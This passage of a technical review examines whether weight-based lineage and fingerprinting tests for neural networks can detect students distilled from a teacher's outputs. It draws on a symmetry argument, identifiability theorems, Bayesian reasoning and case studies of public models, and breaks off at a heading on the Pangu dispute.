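$$\theta_S=g(\theta_T,R)$$

Reordering the teacher's hidden units does not change its outputs. The student therefore receives the same data and ends up with the same weights:

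$$g(\pi\theta_T,R)=g(\theta_T,R)$$

The teacher's initialization and training treat its units alike, so $\pi\theta_T$ has the same distribution as $\theta_T$. Since $R$ is independent of the teacher's weights, one can substitute $\pi\theta_T$ for $\theta_T$ throughout without changing the joint distribution:

$$(\pi\theta_T,\;g(\pi\theta_T,R))\overset{d}{=}(\theta_T,\;g(\theta_T,R))$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". By the previous line, the second entry on the left is simply $\theta_S$, which gives

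$$(\pi\theta_T,\theta_S)\overset{d}{=}(\theta_T,\theta_S)$$

If an auditor knew the student's weights and every possible ordering of the teacher, each ordering would be equally likely to be the real one. The real teacher is therefore no more likely than a shuffled copy to get the highest similarity score. Its rank among the copies is uniformly distributed, and so is the p-value, just as for two unrelated models.

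Each condition in the derivation can fail in practice. The teacher's training must treat its hidden units alike, and this fails if the developer sorts the units by size afterwards. The student's initialization must be independent of the teacher's weights. If the student starts from the teacher's base model, it inherits the order of the units from that model, and shuffling the teacher's units destroys a real correspondence between the two models. The data must depend on the teacher only through its outputs. A developer who also trained the student to reproduce the teacher's internal signals, unit by unit, would give it the order directly.

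Reordering the teacher's units can still change the last digits of its probabilities, because computers round the results of additions. In principle these digits carry information about the order, but ordinary training on text seems unlikely to recover it.

Shuffling the student's hidden units also leads to the same conclusion. If the student's initialization and training treat those units alike, then for any given dataset, even one that depends on the teacher in some unusual way, every order of the trained units is equally likely. For a measure such as the cosine, shuffling the student has the same effect as shuffling the teacher. Irregular training of the teacher would therefore not make the test detect an ordinary student with its own starting weights.

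### Scores that depend on the order of units

The argument covers the raw cosine because the raw cosine depends on the order of a matrix's rows and columns. Zhu and colleagues' reorderings apply to both the hidden units and the residual coordinates, which are the entries of the signal passed between blocks. In an MLP matrix, one kind of reordering shuffles the rows and the other shuffles the columns. If the entries of the teacher's matrix average zero, its cosine with any student matrix, averaged over all these reorderings, is exactly zero.

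The spread is also close to the value for random vectors. Suppose that every row and column of two $h\times d$ matrices averages zero. Over all reorderings, the standard deviation of their cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(h-1)(d-1)}}$$

For the up-projection matrix in one block of Llama-2-7B, which has 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, the spread is 0.00015. The rows and columns of real matrices do not average exactly zero, which can make the spread larger. But the calculation assumes only that the order of the trained weights is random, not that the weights themselves are random numbers.

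The argument also covers the test that matches hidden units and then checks whether each unit matches the one in the same position. Even if a student developed a close counterpart of every hidden unit in its teacher, and the matching step found them all, the test would find no relation, because it measures only whether the counterparts are in the same positions. On average, only one of the 11,008 units would have its counterpart in the same position. The rank correlation would average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{11{,}007}$, or about 0.0095. The p-value that combines the blocks is also valid, because the units in each block can be reordered separately.

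The argument changes slightly for Thakur and Khoury's centred residual signature, which is unaffected by shuffling the hidden units but does depend on the order of the residual coordinates. A reordering $Q$ of those coordinates changes the teacher's centred product $R_\ell$ to $QR_\ell Q^{\top}$ but leaves the model's outputs the same. A fresh student's weights therefore do not depend on the order of its teacher's coordinates. If the off-diagonal entries of $R_\ell$ average zero, the expected similarity between the teacher's and student's centred products is again zero.

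Thakur and Khoury also have to centre the product, because the identity matrix stays the same under every reordering ($QIQ^{\top}=I$). Two independently trained models can therefore share a component along the identity even if their coordinates are in unrelated orders, and centring removes this similarity. The final score still tends to be slightly positive, even for unrelated models, because the method chooses the best pairing of blocks. Thakur and Khoury set their threshold from a sample of independent models instead of shuffled copies, so this argument is a reason to expect a low score for a fresh student but does not give an exact error rate.

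### Scores that ignore the order of units

If PERMTEST compared singular values or standard deviations, which reordering leaves unchanged, every shuffled copy would tie with the original. The p-value would then be uniform, and so uninformative, for any pair of models, including a parent and its fine-tune. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem with the divergence between two models' output probabilities, and could report only the raw score. The symmetry argument therefore does not rule out that a student acquires its teacher's spectrum or layer-by-layer pattern of standard deviations.

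The argument does not cover the test based on gate and up-projection values either. Reordering the teacher's units changes both of that test's matchings in the same way, so their agreement stays the same. The test could detect a student that developed a counterpart of each teacher unit with similar gate and up-projection values. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with retrained layers shows that this can happen under favourable conditions. AWM, Zeng and colleagues' method, is also outside the argument because it uses the token embeddings to undo a reordering before comparing weights.

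There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, because distillation can make the internal signals of two models more alike. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in whether they learned from a teacher's outputs or from the correct labels. They compared each student's internal features with the teacher's using CKA, the measure that AWM applies to weights. As the students got more data, the distilled ones aligned with the teacher much more steeply than those trained on labels, and their alignment was high even with a small part of the dataset. The result shows that something about a teacher's internal organisation can pass through its outputs. It does not show that a test on weights alone would find the resemblance, because comparing features requires running images through both models.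 Experiments are needed to find out whether comparing spectra, standard deviations or unit matchings would reveal it.

### When outputs determine the weights

In some networks, the outputs contain almost all the information there is about the weights. Take a network with one input $x$ and one hidden unit, using the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$f(x)=2\max(0,\,3x-6)$$

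The graph is flat up to $x=2$ and then rises with a slope of 6. Anyone can read the bend and the slope off the graph, but the formula $6\max(0,\,x-2)$ also produces it. The outputs determine the weights except for how the 6 is factored into the incoming and outgoing weights. With several hidden units, their order would also be undetermined.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that the same can be true of deep networks. They considered ReLU networks with one output and at least two units in each hidden layer, in which no layer is wider than the one before. For every such architecture, there is a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. If another network with the same architecture gives the same outputs throughout an open region of inputs, it must have the same weights apart from these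 two changes. (The theorem excludes certain degenerate networks, but almost all networks qualify.)

The proof uses the boundaries where the graph bends, which are the inputs at which some hidden unit switches on or off. For a unit in the first layer, the boundary is a plane whose equation gives the unit's weights up to scale. For a unit in a deeper layer, the boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

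*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) uses this geometry to recover a network's weights. Its algorithm queries the network at points along a line through the input space and searches for places where the slope changes. It fits a plane at each of these places and checks whether the plane continues far away. If it does, the plane belongs to a unit in the first layer. The amount by which a deeper unit's boundary bends where it crosses another unit's boundary then gives the weight between the two units. In experiments on small networks, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors.

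These results do not extend to all networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that almost every ReLU architecture has a region of weight settings that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. They also constructed a region where this fails, in which the weights can change continuously without affecting the outputs even though no unit can be removed. They note that researchers have only recently begun to classify which weight changes leave a transformer's outputs the same.

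If a student imitated its teacher perfectly and the teacher's weights were of the identifiable kind, the student would have the same weights, reordered and rescaled. Consistent with the symmetry argument, a test that compares units position by position would still miss the student, but a test that ignores order and scale could recognise it. So there is no general theorem that weights can never reveal descent through generated data. For students of such teachers, weight tests that ignore order fail only to the extent that real distillation falls short of perfect imitation.

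### Why ordinary distillation falls short of this

The theorems require far more information than a distilled student gets. Phuong and Lampert assume that two networks agree at every point in a continuous region of inputs, but a language model's user can submit only sequences of tokens. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm chooses each query based on earlier answers, but a developer usually collects answers to a fixed set of prompts. Rolnick and Körding note that recovering a network from inputs drawn in advance is hard in general, and that their method fails when the outputs are noisy. Hard labels are very noisy because each token is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities.

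The two networks also need the same architecture. A student with 1 billion parameters cannot contain a reordered copy of a teacher with 8 billion.

Two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same outputs can have very different weights. Phuong and Lampert suggest that the range of weights that allows approximate imitation might be disproportionately larger than the range that allows exact imitation. They describe the relation between closeness of function and closeness of weights as poorly understood. A student with a very low loss might therefore have weights unlike its teacher's.

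Students often do not imitate their teachers very closely. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained small image classifiers to imitate teachers with the same architecture, so copying the teacher's weights would have been a perfect solution. After 300 passes through the training images, the student's top choice agreed with the teacher's on 79% of them. After 5,000 passes, far more than developers normally use, agreement was only 83.3%.

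To find out why, Stanton and colleagues started the student at different points between a random initialization $\theta_r$ and the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$:

$$\theta_s=\lambda\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or less, the student ended up in a separate region of weights with a higher loss and often disagreed with the teacher. With $\lambda$ at 0.375, the student moved into the same region as the teacher and reached nearly 100% agreement. If the two starting vectors are perpendicular and equally long, these values of $\lambda$ correspond to initial cosines of 0.32 and 0.51. A random initialization has practically no chance of starting that close to the teacher.

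The same researchers compared students that started from the teacher's initial weights with students that started from new random ones. The two groups agreed with the teacher on test images about equally often (77.1% and 77.2%). In Zhu and colleagues' terms, only the second group is independent of the teacher, so students can imitate a teacher equally well whether or not they share its starting weights.

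A student can closely imitate its teacher in easier cases. When Stanton and colleagues used a small network for handwritten characters and a very large set of images, student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of test examples. They did not compare the students' weights with the teachers'. Work on language models, such as *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, relies partly on such earlier findings, but *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) also cites language-model research in which an accurate student did not necessarily agree closely with its teacher.

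### What a negative result does to the probabilities

The practical consequence is easiest to see with Bayes' theorem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a suspect model inherited its weights from model A, and a 70% chance that it has no connection with A. The auditor runs a test at the 5% level, so an unrelated model gets a negative result 95% of the time. Suppose the test also has 99% power, which means that it misses only 1% of real weight descendants. After a negative result, the probability of inherited weights is

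$$\frac{0.30\times0.01}{0.30\times0.01+0.70\times0.95}\approx0.0045$$

or about 0.45%. The negative result has almost ruled out this explanation.

Now suppose that the 30% chance is instead that the suspect is a fresh student of A. If the symmetry argument covers the test, a fresh student gets a negative result 95% of the time, exactly like an unrelated model:

$$\frac{0.30\times0.95}{0.30\times0.95+0.70\times0.95}=0.30$$

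The probability is still 30%. A positive result would also leave it at 30%, because both kinds of model test positive 5% of the time. Improving the test's power to detect fine-tunes would not change this.

In a real investigation, the auditor would have to consider all the explanations together. If inherited weights and distillation each start at 30%, a negative result changes the probabilities as follows:

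| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of a negative result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect inherited A's weights | 30% | 1% | 0.45% |
| The suspect is a fresh student of A | 30% | 95% | 42.7% |
| Neither | 40% | 95% | 56.9% |

Distillation is still three-quarters as likely as no connection, as it was before the test.

An auditor using a test that ignores the order of units needs to know how often it detects students that had their own starting weights. Suppose the auditor initially puts the probability of distillation at 30% and of no connection at 70%. If the test detected 20% of such students, a negative result would lower the probability of distillation to about 26.5%. If it detected 90%, the same result would lower it to about 4%. The detection rate can't be derived mathematically, so researchers have to measure it on students whose history they know.

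## Experiments that ran weight tests on distilled students

Thakur and Khoury distilled newly initialized students from known teachers and ran weight tests on them, though the students were small. Other experiments are less direct evidence of how often a weight test detects such students. Some compared separately initialized models that learned from the same data, some used students that kept inherited weights, and one rebuilt single layers of a network from their outputs.

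### Small students trained from scratch

Thakur and Khoury trained eight small language models, which they call roots, for three epochs on 50,000 samples from TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories. Each root has a GPT-2-style architecture with six blocks and about 30 million parameters. From each root they made seven descendants: a fine-tune, a model with a merged adapter, three pruned copies and two quantized copies. They also distilled each root into one student, which started from new random weights.

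Each student's loss gave equal weight to the next-token loss on the stories and the divergence from the teacher's probabilities. The divergence was computed at a temperature of 2, which flattens both models' probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more. The students made two passes through the data.

Thakur and Khoury kept three roots for the final test and scored them with their centred residual signature, which compares products of weight matrices block by block.

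| Model compared with a root | Pairs | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Copy with a merged adapter | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tune | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned copy (30–70% of weights removed) | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained root | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No student or independent root scored above 0.004. Chance alone would produce scores about this large, because two unrelated random matrices with 384 rows and columns, the size in these models, typically have a cosine of about 1/384, or 0.003. The symmetry argument also predicts a score near zero.

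Three students are too few to estimate a detection rate. A test that detected half of all fresh students would still miss three in a row one time in eight. But the test missed these three by a wide margin, since the lowest-scoring descendant scored about 200 times higher than any of them.

A more serious limit is that distillation barely increased the students' agreement with their teachers. A student's top choice for the next token matched its teacher's 79% of the time, compared with about 77.6% for an independently trained model, so distillation removed only about one in sixteen disagreements. The small difference is unsurprising, because all the models learned from the same simple stories. Thakur and Khoury take the weight-test result as confirmation that their score detects shared parameters and not mimicry. The result is consistent with that, but distillation produced very little mimicry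 to detect. A student that agreed with its teacher on 99% of tokens would be a much harder test.

They also distilled students from small MLP networks trained on artificial regression tasks. In the larger version of this experiment, each of three roots had 25 descendants and 28 unrelated models, including three distilled students. Descendants scored at least 0.58, and unrelated models scored at most 0.20. The unrelated models averaged 0.08, but this average includes both students and independent models, so it can't show whether the students scored slightly higher than the independent models.

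### How the benchmark treats a method that detects distillation

Thakur and Khoury ran six other methods on the GPT-2 pairs and on a set of 52 MLP pairs. They report each method's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-descendant. The raw weight cosine had an AUROC of 1.0 on both sets, so every student scored below every descendant on that measure too.

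Even when the AUROC is 1.0, students may score higher than independent models. If descendants scored 0.9, students 0.3 and independent models 0, for example, the AUROC would still be 1.0. This matters most for the comparison of singular values, because the symmetry argument does not cover measures that ignore the order of units. That method had an AUROC of 1.0 on the MLP pairs, which included six students, and 0.73 on the GPT-2 pairs. These figures leave open whether a student's singular values are closer to its teacher's than an independent model's are.

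The benchmark labels distilled students as non-descendants, which is correct for weight ancestry, but a method that detected a student's teacher would rank the student too high and get a lower AUROC. This might affect two of the weaker methods in the comparison, CKA and IPGuard, because both respond to how a model behaves, which distillation changes. CKA is applied here to the models' internal features. IPGuard finds inputs near the boundary between two of a classifier's answers and checks whether the suspect model treats them in the same way. Thakur and Khoury adapted it for models that are not classifiers.

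The largest possible effect of the labels is easy to calculate. The GPT-2 set has 24 non-descendants, of which three are students. If a method ranked all three above every descendant and made no other mistakes, its AUROC would be

$$\frac{24-3}{24}=0.875$$

The MLP set has six students among its 22 non-descendants, so the corresponding figure is 16/22, or about 0.727. An AUROC below these values must be partly due to other errors.

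| Method | MLP pairs | GPT-2 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| IPGuard | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| AUROC if students were the only errors, all ranked first | 0.727 | 0.875 |

The labels could therefore explain all of CKA's loss on the MLP pairs and all of IPGuard's loss on the GPT-2 pairs, but not the other two results. Separate scores for students and independent models would show how much the labels matter.

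There is other evidence that both methods are weak at this task. Thakur and Khoury also built 40 pairs without any students, by copying some of a reference model's blocks into an independent model or by averaging the two models' weights. They counted a pair as related if at least half of the result came from the reference. CKA had an AUROC of 0.81 for copied blocks and 0.78 for averages. IPGuard had 0.45 for averages, slightly worse than chance, and 0.05 for copied blocks, which means it almost always ranked unrelated pairs above related ones. Detecting partial inheritance is a different task from detecting a fine-tune, but distilled students could not have lowered these scores.

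*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) reports two reasons why CKA can give high scores to unrelated models. The first is that the usual formula is biased when there are few samples and many dimensions. With 200 samples in 8,192 dimensions, it gave 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random features, while a corrected formula gave 0.001. The second is that training itself seems to make the features of unrelated models more alike. Seven pretrained language models with no derivation relationship still averaged 0.69 on the corrected measure, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. Thakur and Khoury's roots share both an architecture and a dataset, so this effect may well have lowered CKA's AUROC without any contribution from distillation.

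### Separately initialized models with the same training data

A student often shares more with its teacher than the answers it was trained on, because both models may have also learned from much of the same text. Comparing Zhu and colleagues' two separately initialized OLMo models checks whether shared data alone can produce a match, since neither was a student of the other.

The full results include tests that match hidden units by weights or activations, a test that uses the distance between the raw weights, and the alignment test for gated MLPs. The alignment test compares two matchings with each other, so the order of units does not affect its result.

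| Training tokens | Up-projection weights | Hidden activations | Weight distance | Alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.07 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.06 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.93 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.64 | 0.027 |

Only the last alignment test result is below 0.05. Among 16 p-values, an average of 0.8 would fall below 0.05 by chance, and the same test gives values below $2.2\times10^{-308}$ on related models. The four alignment values also fall steadily during training, which might suggest that the models were slowly becoming more alike, though four independent values would fall in that order one time in 24. The better evidence against a real trend comes from the 141 independent pairs of Llama-style models that Zhu and colleagues tested. Most of those models had far more training than these two, yet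 the alignment test gave no excess of low values. The OLMo experiment covers only the start of training, since its 18 billion tokens are less than 1% of what Llama 2 was trained on.

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about initialization, that its method can tell apart two models that differ only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. The method relies on an untrained language model already preferring some tokens. When Tong and colleagues gave an untrained Llama-style model 10,000 sequences of random tokens, about 20% of the vocabulary accounted for its top choice on 80% of them. A different seed produced a different set of preferred tokens. Training changes these preferences almost completely. The correlation between a model's preferences before and after training was only about 0.006, but it was consistently above the random baseline.

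The test looks for this trace in four steps:

1. It feeds both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of token embeddings.
2. For each model, it averages the outputs over all sequences and keeps the positions with the lowest averages. A position is either a token or an entry in the model's final hidden state. The later steps use only positions that both models have in common.
3. At each shared position, it ranks the sequences by each model's output, after rescaling the outputs to relative probabilities. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree, by taking the share of sequence pairs that both models put in the same order and subtracting the share that they put in opposite orders.
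4. It compares these correlations with correlations between random numbers. A p-value below 0.01 counts as shared lineage.

Although the method reads outputs, it needs access to the weights, because a normal user can submit only tokens and not arbitrary vectors.

Tong and colleagues trained small Llama-style models from four seeds on the same 10 billion tokens, in the same order. Comparing each trained model with its own untrained version always gave a p-value below 0.01, while comparing it with untrained versions from other seeds gave p-values from 0.035 to 0.956. The separation was narrower for Qwen-style models, where two of the four pairs from different seeds had p-values between 0.026 and 0.043 on the hidden-state version of the test. We would expect fewer such low values from unrelated models, so the strict threshold of 0.01 matters.

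A second experiment compared trained models. Tong and colleagues took the Llama-style model from seed 1000 and trained one copy further on TinyStories and another on computer code. They did the same with a model from seed 123, which had originally been trained on the same corpus in a different order. Their method linked the seed-1000 base model to both of its descendants and to neither of the seed-123 descendants (p-values of at least 0.479).

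For comparison, they ran the method of Yoon and colleagues, which correlates the standard deviations of attention weights across layers. Among the models trained on TinyStories, the true descendant scored 1.000, but the unrelated model scored 0.950, also well above the threshold of 0.8. In the Qwen-style version, the two unrelated models scored 0.913 and 0.916. A high score for a fresh student would therefore be hard to interpret, because a model with no teacher can score above 0.9 after similar training.

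Tong and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods largely track training data, but the evidence is less clear than they suggest. All four earlier methods in the comparison missed the Llama-style descendant trained on code, partly because the threshold was fixed. For example, the raw weight cosine was 0.585 for the true descendant and 0.301 for the unrelated model, so a lower threshold would have separated them. In the Qwen-style version, three of the four methods identified the descendant trained on code.

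None of these experiments tested a student that started from a new seed and was trained on another model's outputs. The symmetry argument gives some reason to expect that SeedPrints would not link such a student to its teacher. Reordering the coordinates of the teacher's internal signal changes how the teacher responds to a given random vector, but not how it responds to text. A student trained on the teacher's text therefore gets no information about which response goes with which vector. The argument does not guarantee the error rate, because SeedPrints compares its correlations with random numbers rather than with reordered copies of the teacher.

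### Distillation experiments in which the student kept inherited weights

Some lineage papers report excellent results under the heading "distillation". These can be misread as showing that weight tests detect a teacher.

The oldest example here is *Neural Lineage*, which Yu and Wang presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. It introduced the task of identifying which of several candidate parents a model was fine-tuned from. Their most accurate method is a small neural network, trained on pairs of models whose relationship was known. It takes the weights and internal features of a candidate and a child and scores how likely the candidate is to be the child's parent. They also proposed a simpler method that needs no training. It uses the candidate's gradient to estimate how fine-tuning would change the candidate's features, then measures how close the result is to the child.

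In the distillation experiment in *Neural Lineage*, every student was a fine-tune of a candidate parent. According to the paper's supplement, the six candidate parents were ResNet18 image classifiers pretrained on the large ImageNet dataset. The researchers fine-tuned them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and added a loss that pulled each student's outputs towards those of a separate teacher. The teacher was a fine-tune of a seventh ResNet18. Removing students with low accuracy left 168 models.

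The trained detector identified the correct weight parent for 99.07% of the children, versus 99.21% in the closest comparison without a teacher. Yu and Wang describe the teacher's influence as a possible way to disguise a model's lineage, but it had little effect on this detector. It affected some of the other measures more. For example, CKA's accuracy fell from 68.45% to 44.03%.

The experiment could not show whether the detector can identify a teacher, because neither the teacher nor the model the teacher came from was among the candidates. The basic method also has no "no parent" option, so it would have to match a fresh student to one of the six candidates. In another experiment, the researchers added this option and tested it on models fine-tuned from a parent they had removed from the list. The detector correctly identified over 99% of these as having no listed parent, but it had been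 trained on other fine-tunes of the missing parent. Fresh students would have been a different kind of model from those in its training data.

A similar problem affects the distillation results in *SeedPrints*. Tong and colleagues tested their method on LeafBench, a benchmark of 58 public models, and reported an AUROC of 1.0 for distilled models. The method of Yoon and colleagues and the invariant-term fingerprint from *HuRef* did equally well. But the benchmark lists each of the six distilled models as a derivative of the base model whose weights it uses, so the correct answer is the source of the weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for instance, counts as a descendant of Qwen2.5-14B. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is not among the 58 models, so no method could match the student to it.

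Zhu and colleagues also found a strong link between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, with a value of about $10^{-63}$ on the first MLP, and they list the pair as not independent. Their definition counts a student with its own random initialization as independent, so the label makes sense only if DistilGPT2 started from some of GPT-2's weights. In that case, the match is not evidence that a teacher's outputs left a trace.

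### Layers rebuilt from their outputs

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Vicuna comes closest to an exception. The alignment test linked Llama 2 to MLPs retrained from random weights.

The links were extremely strong, with values between $10^{-614}$ and $10^{-174}$ in 31 of the 32 blocks. The exception was block 31, at about $10^{-26}$. Its new layer also imitated the old one least well, with a final error almost 200 times the next highest. This suggests that closer imitation produces a stronger link, but different blocks' outputs can differ in size, so the errors are not directly comparable.

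Zhu and colleagues found the same effect in models without gate matrices, for which the test compares gated MLPs trained to imitate the original ones. The test gave a value of about $10^{-61}$ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, although each imitation had its own random initialization. For three pairs of independent models, the values were between 0.36 and 0.77. The imitations resembled each other only when the original MLPs were related.

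The Vicuna experiment simulated an attempt to hide a model's origin. If many different sets of weights could produce the same layer outputs, retraining from random weights should have found a set that the test could not match to the original. Instead, in every block, retraining produced weights whose internal structure the test could match. A single MLP therefore seems to behave much like networks whose outputs determine their weights up to reordering and rescaling.

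Learning from a chatbot's text differs from this first in the amount and kind of data. Each new layer was trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 5,000 random vectors, or 50 million examples. The vectors pointed in all directions, so they tested the original layer's response far more thoroughly than ordinary text would. The target for each vector was the original layer's full output, a list of 4,096 numbers. A student trained on hard labels gets only one token per position, and even soft labels give only the probabilities from the end of the whole network.

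The rest of the network also stayed in place, so the new layer received its inputs in the coordinates that Vicuna had inherited from Llama 2 and had to return its outputs in the same coordinates. A student trained from scratch develops its own coordinates, and the teacher's text does not show which ones the teacher uses.

Finally, the new layer was trained to reproduce the function of only one layer. A student trained to imitate a whole model learns from the combined effect of all the teacher's blocks, and could divide the computation among its own blocks differently. Its third block need not do what the teacher's third block does, so even a test that ignores the order of units may find no match.

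Very close imitation of a whole model might still leave a similar trace. To test this directly, researchers would distil a large student from random weights until it agreed closely with a teacher of the same architecture, then apply the alignment test to the pair. They would also need a control model trained on the same text without the teacher, because shared data alone can raise some scores. Thakur and Khoury's students had the right kind of initialization, but they were small and agreed with their teachers only slightly more often than independent models did.

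## What weight tests report about public models trained on other models' outputs

Developers made many of the public models that learned from another model's outputs by taking an existing base model, often one pretrained at another company, and fine-tuning it on the teacher's answers. A weight test on such a model usually shows a strong match with the base model, but it does not detect the teacher whose behaviour the developers wanted to copy.

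### A reasoning model with two parents

DeepSeek-R1 is a large model that works through problems in long passages of written reasoning. Its developer, DeepSeek, also released smaller models that reason in the same style. It made one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by fine-tuning Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on text generated with R1. The smaller model's weights therefore derive from Alibaba's model, while its reasoning style comes from R1.

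Chen and colleagues correlated the student's layer-by-layer curves of weight magnitude with those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got 0.999. By this measure, the student is clearly a Qwen derivative, because in their main experiments models with a common base always scored at least 0.997, while models of different sizes from one series never scored above 0.930. Unrelated models averaged 0.311.

The student matches the source of its weights, as in the similar results in *SeedPrints*, although the result is labeled "data distillation". Chen and colleagues were testing whether distillation would hide the base model, and they did not compare the student with R1.

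A second measure, subspace alignment, responds more to what happens after pretraining. For each weight matrix, it takes the 256 output directions that the matrix amplifies most and checks how well the two models' sets of directions overlap. It keeps only the three worst-aligned directions in the three worst layers, then averages over seven kinds of matrix. A score of 1 means that even these directions coincide. The R1 student scored only 0.401 against its base, but results from other models in the same experiments show why the drop should not be attributed to R1.

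| Model compared with its starting point | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 10% of the Alpaca dataset | 0.976 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on all of Alpaca | 0.889 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on R1's text | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on written reasoning | 0.358 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rounded to 4-bit precision | 0.357 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.356 |

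The score measures how far some directions in the weights have turned, but it does not identify the cause. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, which involves no teacher, lowered the score further than training on R1's text did. The two Qwen3 models have almost the same score, although one learned from example answers and the other from rewards.

Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions with answers, which Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. In the Alpaca rows, alignment with Llama fell steadily as Chen and colleagues used more of this data, while the coarser magnitude score stayed at 0.998 or above. They had no comparison model fine-tuned on the same amount of human-written text, so the fall cannot be attributed to the OpenAI model's text and may only reflect more training.

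### Vicuna and Orca 2 in the Llama family tree

The 21 Llama-style models that Zhu and colleagues tested fall into six families, each with its own initialization. Some of them learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Version 1.1 started from Meta's original Llama and version 1.5 from Llama 2, which Meta had pretrained separately. Microsoft also started Orca 2 from Llama 2 and trained it largely on answers from OpenAI's models.

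| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Source of weights | Teacher | p-value, up-projection weights | p-value, hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | below $2.2\times10^{-308}$ | below $2.2\times10^{-308}$ |
| Orca 2 | Llama 2 | OpenAI models | below $2.2\times10^{-308}$ | below $2.2\times10^{-308}$ |
| Vicuna v1.1 | Original Llama | ChatGPT | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Original Llama | Own initialization | None | 0.60 | 0.25 |

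All four results are correct about weight ancestry. None of them could show any sign of ChatGPT, because OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's weights and the comparisons were all with Llama 2. An auditor with only this table would put Orca 2 and Vicuna v1.5 in Meta's family and have no reason to think of OpenAI.

The two Vicunas are a better test of whether a shared teacher makes models' weights similar. They have the same architecture, public weights and similar training conversations, but different base models. Zhu and colleagues count models from different families as independent, so this pair is one of the 141 whose alignment-test scores were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. A slight resemblance in one pair could go unnoticed among so many scores, but a link as strong as those between related models could not.

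Even if ChatGPT's text changed both Vicunas in similar ways, this comparison would probably miss the similarity, because fine-tuning makes only a fairly small change to weights already set by two separate pretraining runs, and the hidden units of the two base models are in unrelated orders.

A shared teacher might be easier to detect when the students also share a base model, as Orca 2 and Vicuna v1.5 do. Subtracting Llama 2's weights from each would leave only the changes that fine-tuning made. Bin Adil and Aamir use such differences to identify the models that went into a merge. They report that the changes from separate training runs are usually almost perpendicular, but warn that overlapping training data can make them correlated. If two teams had fine-tuned the same base on the same teacher's answers, comparing the weight changes might link their models. The comparison would not identify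 the teacher, and a correlation could equally mean that one model was a fine-tune of the other. Bin Adil and Aamir discuss overlap as a problem for estimating mixtures and did not try using it to find students of a common teacher.

### Students that also inherited weights from a teacher

Hugging Face trained DistilGPT2 with OpenAI's GPT-2 as the teacher and gave it half as many blocks as GPT-2. Zhu and colleagues' alignment test links DistilGPT2 to GPT-2 about as strongly as it links two ordinary fine-tunes.

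The weights most likely match because Hugging Face copied some of GPT-2's layers as a starting point. It had already built DistilBERT, a sister model, from every second layer of the language model BERT. The match would probably be just as strong if Hugging Face had copied the layers and then trained the model only on human-written text.

Meta pruned its Llama 3.2 models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters from Llama 3.1-8B. It then trained them to match output probabilities from two teachers, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-70B. The 8B model is therefore both a weight ancestor and a teacher, while the 70B model is only a teacher.

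Zhu and colleagues compared every MLP in the small models with every MLP in the 8B model. Each of the 28 blocks in the 3B model matched one of the 32 blocks in the 8B model, in order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no match, so Meta appears to have removed them. Meta also narrowed each MLP from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192, and in the first block the remaining units seem to come from all parts of the original layer.

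The same comparison for the 1B model matched 13 of its 16 blocks. Blocks 7 to 11 match blocks 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 of the 8B model, and the last two match blocks 31 and 32. The three unmatched blocks, 12 to 14, would fit the pattern if they came from blocks 24, 27 and 30, and Meta probably did copy them. Tests can therefore miss inherited weights too, in this case probably because heavier pruning and retraining weakened the resemblance until no pair passed Zhu and colleagues' threshold of $10^{-4}$.

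From the block map, an auditor can tell almost exactly which blocks Meta kept from the 8B model. But the map contains nothing about the 70B model, and it would look much the same if Meta had used a different teacher. If the 3B model had an unusual behavior that only the 70B model shared, an auditor relying on the map would wrongly trace it to the 8B model.

### The Pangu dispute

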